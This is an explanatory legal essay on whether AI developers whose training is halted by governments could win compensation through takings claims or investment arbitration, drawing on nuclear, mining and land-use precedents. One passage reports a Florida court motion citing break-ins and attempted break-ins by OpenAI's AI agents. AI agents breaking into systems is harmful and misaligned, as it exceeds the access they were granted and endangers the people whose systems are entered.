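# Compensation, takings and investment arbitration claims by developers whose AI training is halted

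## What a halted AI developer could claim

A developer could claim compensation from a state that imposes a training halt, meaning a government order or law that stops the developer from starting, continuing or enlarging the training of an AI model. Such an order would be new, but the claim would rest on long-established law. Many constitutions protect owners against governments that take property without paying, and since the late 1950s states have also signed investment treaties, in which each state promises certain protections to investors from the other. Owners of power stations, mines and cigarette brands have brought claims under both when governments stopped or restricted their businesses.

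No AI developer appears to have filed such a claim by early December 2026, although some arbitrations begin without public notice, so there could be one that hasn't been disclosed. The lawsuits on the public record instead seek to stop AI development. On 12 November 2026, a group of nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). No party in that case is seeking compensation from a government.

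### What a halt takes away

To train a leading model, a company rents or builds a cluster of many thousands of specialised chips and runs it for weeks or months. In pretraining, the model learns from large bodies of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens the behaviour that led to success. During training, the company saves copies of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so it can resume from the last copy after an interruption.

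If a developer is ordered to stop halfway through a training run, the loss it can prove most easily is the money it has already spent on computing time, electricity, data and salaries, because it has the invoices. Not all of that money is wasted, since engineers learn from a partial run and may reuse some of the work.

Losses on the cluster are harder to calculate. If the developer owns the cluster, or has leased it for a fixed term, the costs continue while the chips stand idle. But the developer might use the chips to serve existing customers or rent them to another company, and a court would normally deduct what it earned that way, or could reasonably have earned. How much it could recover by renting them out depends on the scope of the halt. Rivals could still rent the chips if the order covered only one company, but they are the most likely renters, and an order against every developer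 in the country would remove them.

The developer could also claim for the half-trained model. The saved copy does not decay, so the developer can resume training from it after a halt of a few weeks. After a year, the copy may be worth very little because competitors elsewhere will have trained better models.

Expected revenue is probably the largest item in a claim and certainly the most speculative. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the three months to June 2026 and made an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to investor information reported by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). A developer with similar finances would have to persuade a court that an unfinished model would have earned more than it cost to finish and run.

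Developers' own pauses give some idea of what a halt would do. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, then resumed part of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold. 刘 reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected a new model soon but said the pause would affect later releases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of 18 August, attributed the pause to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that a coming model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety framework. Another pause followed in September. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic has since delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from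 November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment.

No state ordered these pauses, so no state owes anything for them, but they would matter in a later claim. A developer could use its records from a pause to show what a lost month costs. The government could answer that an order caused little or no loss if it covered weeks when the company had already chosen not to train.

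Unlike a seizure or forced disclosure, a halt leaves the developer with its title, machines and secrets. It takes away time and use, which makes it harder to present as a taking. If officials seize the weights or chips, property changes hands, and the owner has the most familiar kind of claim. If they force the developer to disclose its weights or methods, the developer keeps its copy but permanently loses the secrecy that gave the copy much of its value. A ban on release affects a finished product, which the developer may still be able to use internally or sell abroad. Real orders may combine these measures. For example, a halt under which inspectors copy the weights is also a forced disclosure, and the developer could claim for both.

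### Two routes to money

Both domestic and foreign owners can bring a property claim in the state's own courts. The developer argues that the halt took its property or restricted it beyond what the constitution allows, relying on a clause such as the US Fifth Amendment, which forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation, or Article 14 of Germany's Basic Law. US courts mostly award money in these cases and leave the measure in force. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can strike down a law or require parliament to repair it, but does not itself set the amount of compensation. A developer would challenge a European Commission order in the EU courts in Luxembourg, which can annul the order and, if the breach of law was serious enough, award damages.

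Some of these courts can also suspend an order while the case is pending. Suspension could be worth more than compensation, because the developer's main loss is time and a judgment may take years.

In investor-state arbitration, a foreign investor sues a state before arbitrators, usually three, and usually under an investment treaty. To bring a treaty claim, the investor must have an investment in the state it is suing and come from a country that has a treaty with that state. A company generally cannot bring such a claim against its own government, so OpenAI could not bring one against the United States over a halt in Texas. A foreign shareholder in OpenAI might be able to, if its home country has a treaty with the United States that covers shareholdings.

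Arbitrators award money and seldom order a state to withdraw a measure, and a number of treaties let the state pay damages instead of restoring what it took. More than 150 states have joined the ICSID Convention, the World Bank's treaty on investment disputes, and each must enforce the sums awarded under it as if its own courts had ordered them. The losing side can seek annulment on a few narrow grounds but cannot appeal on the merits. International law holds a state responsible for the acts of its regional governments and courts, so a Florida court's injunction would count as an act of the United States.

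Nearly all investment treaties allow claims for expropriation, the taking of property by a state. Expropriation is indirect when the owner keeps title but loses most of the property's value or use. States may lawfully expropriate for a public purpose, without discrimination and with due process, provided they pay compensation. A training halt would have to qualify as indirect expropriation, and much would depend on whether the tribunal measures the loss against the whole company or the training run alone. The halted run may have lost nearly all its value, yet that loss may be a modest fraction of the value of a company that still sells its older models.

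The corresponding idea in US law is a regulatory taking, a rule that burdens property so heavily that the government must pay as if it had taken the property. US courts decide most of these claims on the facts of each case, and owners usually lose.

The state's main defence will be its police powers, meaning its powers to protect health, safety and order. The proper use of these powers generally does not count as expropriation, even when the owner loses a great deal. Most of the argument is therefore about whether the government used them properly, which depends on whether it acted in good faith, treated like cases alike, and had enough evidence of danger to justify the burden it imposed.

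Fair and equitable treatment is a treaty promise not to treat investors arbitrarily, without due process or against expectations the state created. An investor can prove a breach without showing that it lost most of its investment, so a claim that fails as expropriation may still succeed under this standard. These claims often depend on a legitimate expectation, which is an investor's legally protected reliance on an official promise or legal situation. Tribunals tend to give most weight to specific assurances that officials made to the investor before it invested, and much less to general laws and political speeches.

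Such an expectation might be weak, as events in Washington on 29 September 2026 show. President Trump said that day, "I will never stifle the growth of a technology" that would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and promised that the government would not limit AI development (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A foreign fund that paid for a cluster the following month would certainly quote him. But he was speaking to the general public, and the voluntary accord he signed that day with the heads of the leading companies left open the possibility that its steps would become law. A ministry's letter approving a particular training site would be far better evidence.

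### Who could order a halt in late 2026

Among regulators, the European Commission has the most explicit powers over general-purpose models, but those powers apply more clearly to sales than to training. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets it request that a provider take measures to comply with the Act, mitigate a systemic risk after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these powers from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The Commission could argue in reply that Article 55 obliges providers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic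 risks that stem from "development" as well as from use, and that its 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run. A mitigation request that amounted to a pause in training is therefore conceivable, most plausibly for a new version of a model already on sale, but the developer would have reasonable grounds to challenge it.

No US federal statute appears to expressly authorise any agency to halt AI training. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report very large training runs. The order did not let officials stop those runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. A government lawyer might argue that the Act covers a run if the developer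 has foreign customers or financing, but the argument would be much weaker for a purely domestic run. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents or face civil penalties, but it does not expressly authorise the state to stop a run.

That leaves general state law and the courts. On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion cites break-ins and attempted break-ins by OpenAI's agents, as well as the company's own calls for regulation: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." It was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. Among other things, they want an order barring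 the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. The nonprofits in San Francisco rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance.

A developer would struggle to get compensation for an injunction of this kind. A court that finds a nuisance has decided that the company had no right to carry on the activity, which leaves little property to pay for. The ordinary remedy is an appeal. If a temporary injunction was wrongful, the developer can sometimes recover from the other side's bond, but Florida's rules let the judge waive the bond when the state requests the injunction. The conditional wording would also weaken a claim, because a developer that can end the halt by accepting outside safeguards has lost less than one under a flat ban. Florida's lawyers could say that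 the length of the delay partly depended on OpenAI.

A government might prefer to rest its order on an international finding, meaning an international body's conclusion that a danger exists or that a model has passed a capability threshold. Such a finding may be binding or only advisory. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to write assessments without prescribing policy, so its conclusions are advisory. Secretary-General António Guterres described the panel as giving all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Security Council could go further, because the UN Charter lets it identify a threat to peace and impose measures that all UN members must carry out. But any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can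 veto such a decision. On the public record, the Council has not used this power to limit AI training.

Three calls for something firmer came in November 2026. On 9 November nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call, which commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The French group CeSIA objected that the document lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed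 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that companies prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

This changes what a developer can credibly claim to have expected, though it gives a government no power to halt training that it lacked in October. A company that has promised to build shutdown mechanisms for its training runs, and whose leaders have asked for limits, will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a halt. It could reply that it asked for common rules, with thresholds known in advance, and got an order aimed at one company. The Paris text gives that reply some support, since its signatories also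 agreed on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework".

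## The United States: regulatory takings and the Barnwell nuclear plant

The closest American precedent for a training halt concerns a nuclear plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. Private investors built it in the 1970s, with federal encouragement, to extract uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1977 the federal government stopped the project as part of a campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons. The owners claimed $500 million and got nothing. Whether an AI developer would do better depends partly on rules the Supreme Court set in land disputes, some decided after the Barnwell judgment.

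### Property and the choice of claim

A developer that wants more than $10,000 in compensation from the federal government has to sue in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, known as the Claims Court when it heard the Barnwell case. Appeals go to the Federal Circuit. Owners can sue cities and counties in the ordinary federal courts, but states are largely immune there, so if Florida or California ordered a halt, a developer would probably have to sue in that state's own courts.

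A developer that asks the claims court for money accepts that the halt was lawful, because the Fifth Amendment requires payment for takings that the government is entitled to make. If the government had no right to act, the usual remedy is for a different court to set the measure aside. Judge Yannello therefore assumed in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1987) that the government had validly stopped the Barnwell plant, although the owners disputed this.

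That would be an awkward choice for an AI developer, since no federal statute clearly authorises a halt. A weak legal basis makes the order easier to overturn but weakens the developer's claim for compensation, because only authorised government conduct counts as a taking. However, the Federal Circuit doesn't apply this requirement very strictly. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), it let landlords sue over the pandemic eviction ban, even though the Supreme Court had concluded that the health agency almost certainly lacked the power to impose it.

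The developer must then identify its property. Chips, buildings and leases clearly qualify, and model weights probably do too, as trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that AI companies depend heavily on trade secret law because copyright probably does not cover weights and patents cover few of the improvements that matter. Future profits are a weaker basis for a claim. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), the Court treated a company's assets as property but not the activity of making a profit. A developer would therefore have to present its expected revenue as evidence of what the weights or the cluster were worth.

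If Congress required a licence for large training runs, the developer might also claim compensation for the loss of the licence itself. The Federal Circuit took up a similar question in March 2026. In 2020, the Federal Communications Commission had licensed the company Ligado to offer wireless services on certain radio frequencies, subject to coordination with the Defense Department. Ligado alleges that the department used the frequencies itself and that federal agencies refused the cooperation it needed to meet the licence conditions. Judge Taranto (2026), in *Ligado Networks LLC v. US*, agreed that the claims court could hear the case but did not decide whether Ligado owned anything that the government could take. According to Fed Circuit Blog (2026), Taranto pointed to a clear policy in the Communications Act that a licence creates no property right. Ligado argued that this policy protects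 only the commission, so the company can still assert its rights against other agencies. The lower court now has to examine the statute and the licence in more detail.

Congress could put similar wording into a law on AI training. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) recommend that regulators define what "entitlement" a laboratory has to develop a model and when the entitlement begins. A government worried about compensation would define it narrowly, for example by giving developers no right to train above a threshold until the regulator approves the run.

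### When the loss is total

Once the developer has shown that it owns something, a court asks whether the halt eliminated all economically beneficial use of it. If so, the government usually has to pay, however good its reasons. The rule comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in 1986. Two years later South Carolina passed a law that barred him from building houses on them, and a trial judge found that this made the lots worthless. The Supreme Court held that the state owed compensation unless principles of property or nuisance law already ruled out the houses.

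That exception could matter a great deal for a safety-based halt. Justice Scalia illustrated it with a nuclear power plant that turns out to sit on an earthquake fault. The government can order the company to remove the plant without paying compensation, even if the land has no other profitable use, because the company never had a right to run a reactor there. This holds even if the company learned of the fault only after building. Scalia also acknowledged in the opinion that new knowledge can rule out a use of property that the law previously allowed.

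A government could rely on this example if tests during a training run revealed a dangerous capability. The developer would reply that the danger from an unfinished model is a forecast, unlike a fault that geologists can map. Judges can prohibit a nuisance before it does harm, but they have generally wanted strong proof that the harm is coming. If the nonprofits suing in San Francisco persuaded a court that frontier training is a public nuisance, they would supply much of the proof that a government needs.

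Scalia also distinguished land from personal property, meaning assets other than land. He reasoned that because states have traditionally controlled commerce closely, owners of personal property should know that new rules might make it worthless, at least if its only economic use is sale or manufacture for sale. Chips and model weights are personal property, but the total-loss rule may still apply to them in some cases. Musser describes *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. One of the two judges in the majority applied the total-loss rule to the companies' trade secrets. The other thought the rule covered only land but voted against the law on different grounds.

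In practice, few training halts would cause a total loss, because the chips would still have other profitable uses.

### The *Penn Central* factors

For smaller losses, courts use the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted an office tower of more than fifty storeys above the station, and a developer had agreed to pay at least $3 million a year for the right to build it. The city's landmarks commission refused permission. The Supreme Court considered the economic impact of the refusal, how far it interfered with the owner's investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. It found no taking, partly because the owner could still earn a reasonable return from the existing station.

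The owner had argued that the city took all of its air rights. The Court refused to treat the air above the station as separate property and measured the loss against the whole site. Lawyers call this the denominator problem, because the fraction lost depends on how much property is counted in the denominator.

For a halted developer, the denominator might be the unfinished model, the cluster or the whole company. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), the Supreme Court treated two adjoining riverside lots as one property after considering how state law divided the land, its physical features, and how one lot affected the other's value. A training run has no registered boundaries as land does, so a court would have to adapt this reasoning. The government would argue that the cluster, the new model and the older models all belong to one business. The developer would have a better argument if a separate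 subsidiary owned the cluster, had its own lenders and had built it for this one run. Judges would probably give that structure less weight if the company created it after a halt began to look likely.

Even a large loss may not entitle an owner to compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court let Los Angeles close a brickyard without compensation, although the owner said the land's value would fall from $800,000 to $60,000. Judges of the Court of Federal Claims have usually looked for a loss of well over half, and often more than 85%, before this factor clearly favours the owner.

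After salmonella outbreaks, federal rules barred the egg producer Rose Acre Farms for about two years from selling eggs from infected hen houses as table eggs, though it could still sell them for processing at a lower price. In 2009 the Federal Circuit found no taking. It gave weight to the health purpose of the rules and found that the eggs had lost only about a tenth of their value, though the effect on the company's profits was much greater. An AI developer that finds less profitable work for its chips may be in the same position.

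The developer has some good arguments about its expectations. It didn't need a federal licence to train, and it bought the chips for a lawful activity. The government would answer that the industry's own calls for regulation had given investors fair warning. Governments could sometimes also argue that a rule already in force barred a later buyer's claim altogether, until the Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001). A known rule still counts against the owner in the *Penn Central* test.

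The character of the action usually favours a government that restricts a dangerous activity and takes nothing for its own use. The government could lose much of that advantage if its order covered only one company. The Supreme Court has said the Takings Clause is meant to stop the government from making a few people bear burdens that the public as a whole should carry. A developer whose rivals were still training comparable models would emphasise that principle.

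### Temporary halts

A government that lifts a halt may still owe money for the time it lasted. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the county banned construction in a flood zone after a flood destroyed the buildings at a church's retreat there. The Supreme Court held that if a rule deprives an owner of all use of a property, the government must pay for the time the rule was in force, even if it later withdraws the rule. But the Court only assumed that the ban had done so, and when the case went back to California, an appeals court found no taking because the church could still use the land for some purposes and the county was protecting lives.

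*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) limited what owners could gain from the church's victory. Runoff from new houses was feeding algae in Lake Tahoe, and the planning agency stopped most building on sensitive land for 32 months while it prepared a new plan. The owners argued that they had lost all use of their lots during that time, so the agency automatically owed them compensation. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, refusing to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property. It reasoned that a temporary ban cannot make land worthless because the value returns when the ban ends. Owners must instead use the *Penn Central* test, which includes the length of the ban as one factor. The Court thought that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but it did not make one year a fixed limit.

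This reasoning suits land better than a half-trained model. A vacant lot by Lake Tahoe is much the same after 32 months, but a developer could argue that even a one-year halt permanently destroys the value of the saved copy of its model. This is a good argument, and *Tahoe-Sierra* leaves room for it under the *Penn Central* test. It would be less persuasive if the court measured the loss against the value of the whole company. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), the Federal Circuit compared the loss from a restriction lasting several years with the value of an apartment complex over its remaining life. The loss was 18%, and the court ruled against the owner.

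### Barnwell

Allied Chemical and General Atomic formed a joint venture, Allied-General Nuclear Services, in 1970 to build the Barnwell plant, which was to separate spent fuel into uranium, plutonium and waste. Utilities could have used the uranium and plutonium in new fuel, but plutonium can also be used in bombs. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Allied-General needed one licence to build the plant and another to operate it. The regulator could not grant a licence that would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety.

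The company received its construction permit in December 1970 and started building two months later. After a court ruling in 1971 forced the regulator to tighten its environmental reviews, the company asked to continue building in the meantime. The regulator agreed but told the company to proceed "at their own risk", according to the Justice Department's 1988 Supreme Court brief in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States of America*.

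Federal officials had worked hard to bring the company into this business. Yannello describes how they suggested partners for the venture and arranged to transfer land from a neighbouring federal nuclear site to the county, which was to pass it on to the company. They also gave a predecessor of the company a contract to run a nuclear plant in Idaho so that it could gain experience. As late as April 1976, a federal agency agreed to lend the company uranium to start up the plant. For the purposes of the ruling, the government accepted that these efforts amounted to "inducement" and that the company would not otherwise have invested hundreds of millions of dollars.

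In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reprocessing plant, and by 1976 French and West German companies were negotiating to sell reprocessing technology to Pakistan and Brazil. President Ford said that October that the United States should reprocess fuel only if doing so fitted its international objectives. On 7 April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and announced an international study of alternative fuel cycles. In December the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended most of its licensing proceedings, including the one for Barnwell. It promised to reconsider after the international study and a related American one, which it expected to take about two years.

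The company challenged the decision in the ordinary courts and lost. In 1979 the Third Circuit held that the commission could suspend its work for a sound regulatory reason, and that concern about the spread of nuclear weapons was such a reason. But it warned that the company could return to court if the moratorium lasted unreasonably long, or became in effect a refusal without a finding of danger.

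The commission was concerned that the United States could not credibly ask other countries to give up reprocessing while building up its own industry. It never found that Barnwell itself would be unsafe. The government accepted, again only for the purposes of the ruling, that it had used domestic reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" in international negotiations. A government could similarly argue that it had to halt AI training by its own developers before it could persuade other countries to halt theirs.

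The international study ended in early 1980 without recommending that countries give up reprocessing. The White House nevertheless told the commission that reopening the proceedings would harm national security. When the commission invited comments on whether to resume, the company asked only for more time. It was then discussing selling the plant to the government, but the incoming Reagan administration decided against buying it. President Reagan lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing in October 1981. The company did not ask the commission to resume work on its application, and in March 1983 it sued for $500 million. By then the government had spent about $100 million on research at the plant, though the company had earned no profit from it.

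Yannello dismissed the claim as premature, because the commission had never made a final decision on the operating licence and the company had not pressed it for one. Yannello also explained why the company would have lost anyway. The licensing system was in place before the company built anything, so it could have foreseen any consideration that fell within the Atomic Energy Act. If the commission had relied on considerations outside the Act, the company should have asked another court to overturn the decision. Yannello compared the company to sellers of artificial sweeteners who lost money when scientists linked some of them to cancer, reasoning that investors who would have kept the profits had to accept the loss.

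On 24 February 1988 the Federal Circuit agreed that the government owed nothing and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case for good. The Justice Department summarised the court's reasons in a brief defending the decision. The court said that no owner has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and it accepted the spread of nuclear weapons as such a danger. It also held that the company had built the plant knowing that it might not get an operating licence. The court said that the government could respond to a danger it had not foreseen, and that "the novelty of nuclear fission" made this especially clear. It called the government's encouragement "jawboning", meaning that officials had pressed the company to build but had never promised it a licence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case later that year.

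A supplier's takings claim also failed. NL Industries had invested $15.5 million in equipment to transport spent fuel to Barnwell, according to the Justice Department's *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States of America* (1988). Its own licences were valid, but it had lost its customer. Judge Nichols (1988), in *NL Industries, Inc. v. the United States*, held that losing a customer because of government action against that customer was not a taking. A cloud company whose client has to stop training would face the same objection. NL Industries had also accused the government of breaching an implied contract, and Nichols left that claim for the lower court to consider. An AI company with an actual government commitment may be better off bringing a contract claim.

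The ruling on encouragement would be a serious problem for an AI developer that relied on President Trump's promise not to limit AI. Officials did far more to encourage Barnwell's owners than make speeches, and that still did not help the owners' claim. The ruling on licences is much less damaging, because an AI developer doesn't need an operating licence to start a training run. A halt would stop the developer from doing something lawful, whereas Barnwell's owners never had permission to operate their plant.

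The Federal Circuit's safety reasoning remains a strong argument against claims for partial losses. It is weaker against claims for total losses, because four years later the Supreme Court said in *Lucas* that preventing harm does not by itself excuse the government from paying for a total loss. The government could also cite Barnwell to show that a danger may justify a halt even if the danger depends on what other countries do and no one has found fault with the particular plant. A developer would probably lose a claim over a halt of a few months. Its chances would be better if the halt had lasted for years, the government had never made a finding of danger, and the developer had repeatedly asked for permission to resume.

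It would also have to show that the halt caused the loss. The Justice Department's *NL Industries* brief says Barnwell's owners apparently gave up the plant for economic reasons after Reagan lifted the ban. If they could not have made a profit even without the halt, it may have cost them much less than $500 million.

### Gold mines and TikTok

The wartime gold-mine case, *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), involved businesses that were already operating. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered non-essential gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment would move to mines producing copper and other metals for the war. The order lasted nearly 33 months. The Supreme Court refused compensation, stressing that the government had not occupied the mines, used them or taken possession of their equipment.

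The decision helps a government that halts training, because the mining companies had lost a lawful business that nobody considered dangerous. But the Court said it was reluctant to require payment for restrictions in wartime, when the whole country was making sacrifices, and a peacetime government would find it harder to use that argument.

Whether the government took possession could still decide a case. If officials halted a private training run and then used the cluster for government work, they would be taking possession of it, which the Court said the government had not done with the gold mines. Possession also matters under the Atomic Energy Act. In the Barnwell case, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that the Act requires compensation when the government occupies or operates a private nuclear facility.

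In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided by the D.C. Circuit in December 2024, TikTok argued that a security law was a taking because it would destroy the value of its US business. The law required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The judges replied that ByteDance could avoid a total loss by selling. TikTok said a sale was impractical, but the judges attributed much of the difficulty to Chinese export controls. The Supreme Court upheld the law against a free speech challenge the following month and did not address the takings claim.

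TikTok had argued only that it faced a total loss, so the case is little guide to how it would have done under *Penn Central*. But it does suggest that a court would not find a total loss if the developer could end the halt by accepting outside safeguards. The developer's best answer would be that the condition was impossible to meet, for example because nobody yet knew how to provide the required proof of safety. The government would then have created the difficulty itself, whereas ByteDance could blame China for at least part of its difficulty.

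### Trade secrets and shares

Developers have a stronger claim when a government makes them disclose information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data to sell its products. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed that trade secrets in that data would stay confidential. The Supreme Court held that using or disclosing those secrets in breach of the guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it then knew what the agency might do with it.

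The AI company xAI is now testing how far this protection goes. A California law known as AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. In December 2025 xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing the law against it, arguing in part that the summaries would take its trade secrets. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but the company had to show that it was likely to. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that, for its takings claim, xAI needed to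 show that the information it would have to publish was actually a trade secret. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse the ruling, and that the court had not published a decision ten days later.

Even if xAI wins, a halted developer could use only part of xAI's argument. A company whose secrets are published can plausibly claim a total loss, but a halt leaves the developer's secrets intact. The developer would still have to prove how much value it had lost, and xAI's experience suggests that the developer should bring specific evidence about its own model.

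*Monsanto* also suggests that a legislature could reduce its exposure by passing a licensing law that allowed the regulator to suspend training runs, since developers that then applied for a licence would know the terms. Musser recommends a similar approach to disclosure, but notes that some scholars consider it unconstitutional to make companies give up property rights in return for a licence. They can cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a requirement that raisin growers hand over part of their crop to the government. The Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit comparable to Monsanto's permission to sell pesticides. "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack," it said. A government defending an AI licensing law would need to persuade the court that permission to train frontier models is more like permission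 to sell pesticides than permission to sell raisins.

*Horne* also confirmed that the government must pay when it appropriates personal property, just as it must for land. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take 50% of the stock of the leading AI companies, on the ground that they had built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. The rule in *Horne* makes his plan much more vulnerable to a takings claim than a halt to training would be. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* argues that taking any share of the stock would be outright confiscation.

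Sanders called the measure a one-time tax. That label has some legal importance because the Federal Circuit held in *Commonwealth Edison Company v. United States* (2001) that the Takings Clause does not apply to laws that require companies to pay money. But Sanders wanted stock, partly to give the government a say in how the companies were run. A transfer of shares and control looks much more like the raisin growers' case than a tax bill. Under a halt, shareholders would keep all their shares, though the shares might be worth less.

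### Data-centre moratoria

The closest thing to a test case in 2026 came from local governments that stopped companies from building data centres. In May, Hill County in Texas adopted a moratorium of up to one year. RCM Hill, a developer that had spent 16 months and more than $1 million assembling about 800 acres, sued on 27 May and warned that the county could be liable for more than $100 million, according to The Lakelander's *Developer sues over data center moratorium* (2026). The law firm K&L Gates described the suit as a takings-based claim in *Machines Fight Back* (2026).

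On 4 June, about two weeks after adopting the moratorium, the county commissioners voted unanimously to repeal it and replaced it with a checklist for developers. Goldenstein (2026) reported in *Texas county rescinds its data center moratorium after $100 million lawsuit* that the county judge, who heads the commission, still considered the moratorium a success but thought the checklist was legally sounder. By repealing the moratorium quickly, the county avoided a ruling on whether a one-year pause was a taking. The repeal also shows that a large claim can influence a small government before any court has considered it. A claim of that size would put much less pressure on the federal government.

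Other developers have mostly relied on different rights. In North Carolina, Eco TIP sued Chatham County over a 12-month moratorium that blocked a 750-megawatt project. The company says it had invested $11 million, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). In its complaint, Eco TIP (2026) argues that a zoning permit the county had already issued gave the company a vested right to build, and that taking this right away violated due process. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026) reports that a New Jersey builder is seeking $300 million from officials in Monroe Township on equal protection and free speech grounds.

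Eco TIP's argument depends on a permit, which AI developers currently lack. A permit for a particular project can give the owner a much clearer right than a general freedom to build or to train. The law firm Vorys advises that developers without vested rights may still have a takings claim, particularly if a government keeps extending a moratorium, applies it selectively or uses it as a permanent ban. An AI developer would look for the same weaknesses in a training halt. A government could reduce the risk by setting an end date, publishing the evidence it relied on and applying the halt to every developer whose models presented the same danger.

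## Germany's nuclear phase-out in the courts

Unlike the Barnwell plant, which never opened, Germany's reactors had been producing electricity for decades when parliament set closing dates for all of them in 2011. Their owners did better in court than Barnwell's, but only on a small part of what they lost. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament was entitled to close the reactors but had to provide a settlement for two kinds of loss (*Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, 2016). The government lost a separate dispute over the three months after the Fukushima accident, when ministers shut the oldest reactors without a new law.

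### From phase-out to extension and back

In 2001 the German government and the utilities agreed to phase out nuclear power, and a 2002 law put the agreement into effect. The law gave each plant an allowance of electricity it could still generate, based on an operating life of 32 years. A plant had to close once it had used up its allowance, but the law set no fixed closing date. A company could transfer allowances between plants, usually from an older one to a newer one. RWE also received an allowance for its Mülheim-Kärlich plant, which had already closed for good. In exchange, RWE dropped a compensation suit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrew its application for a licence.

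The government that took office in 2009 wanted to keep nuclear power for longer as a "bridging technology". In late 2010 parliament granted extra allowances for about 12 years of operation per plant. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan and three reactor cores melted down. Within four days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government suspended the extension and agreed with state leaders to take the seven oldest working reactors offline for three months.

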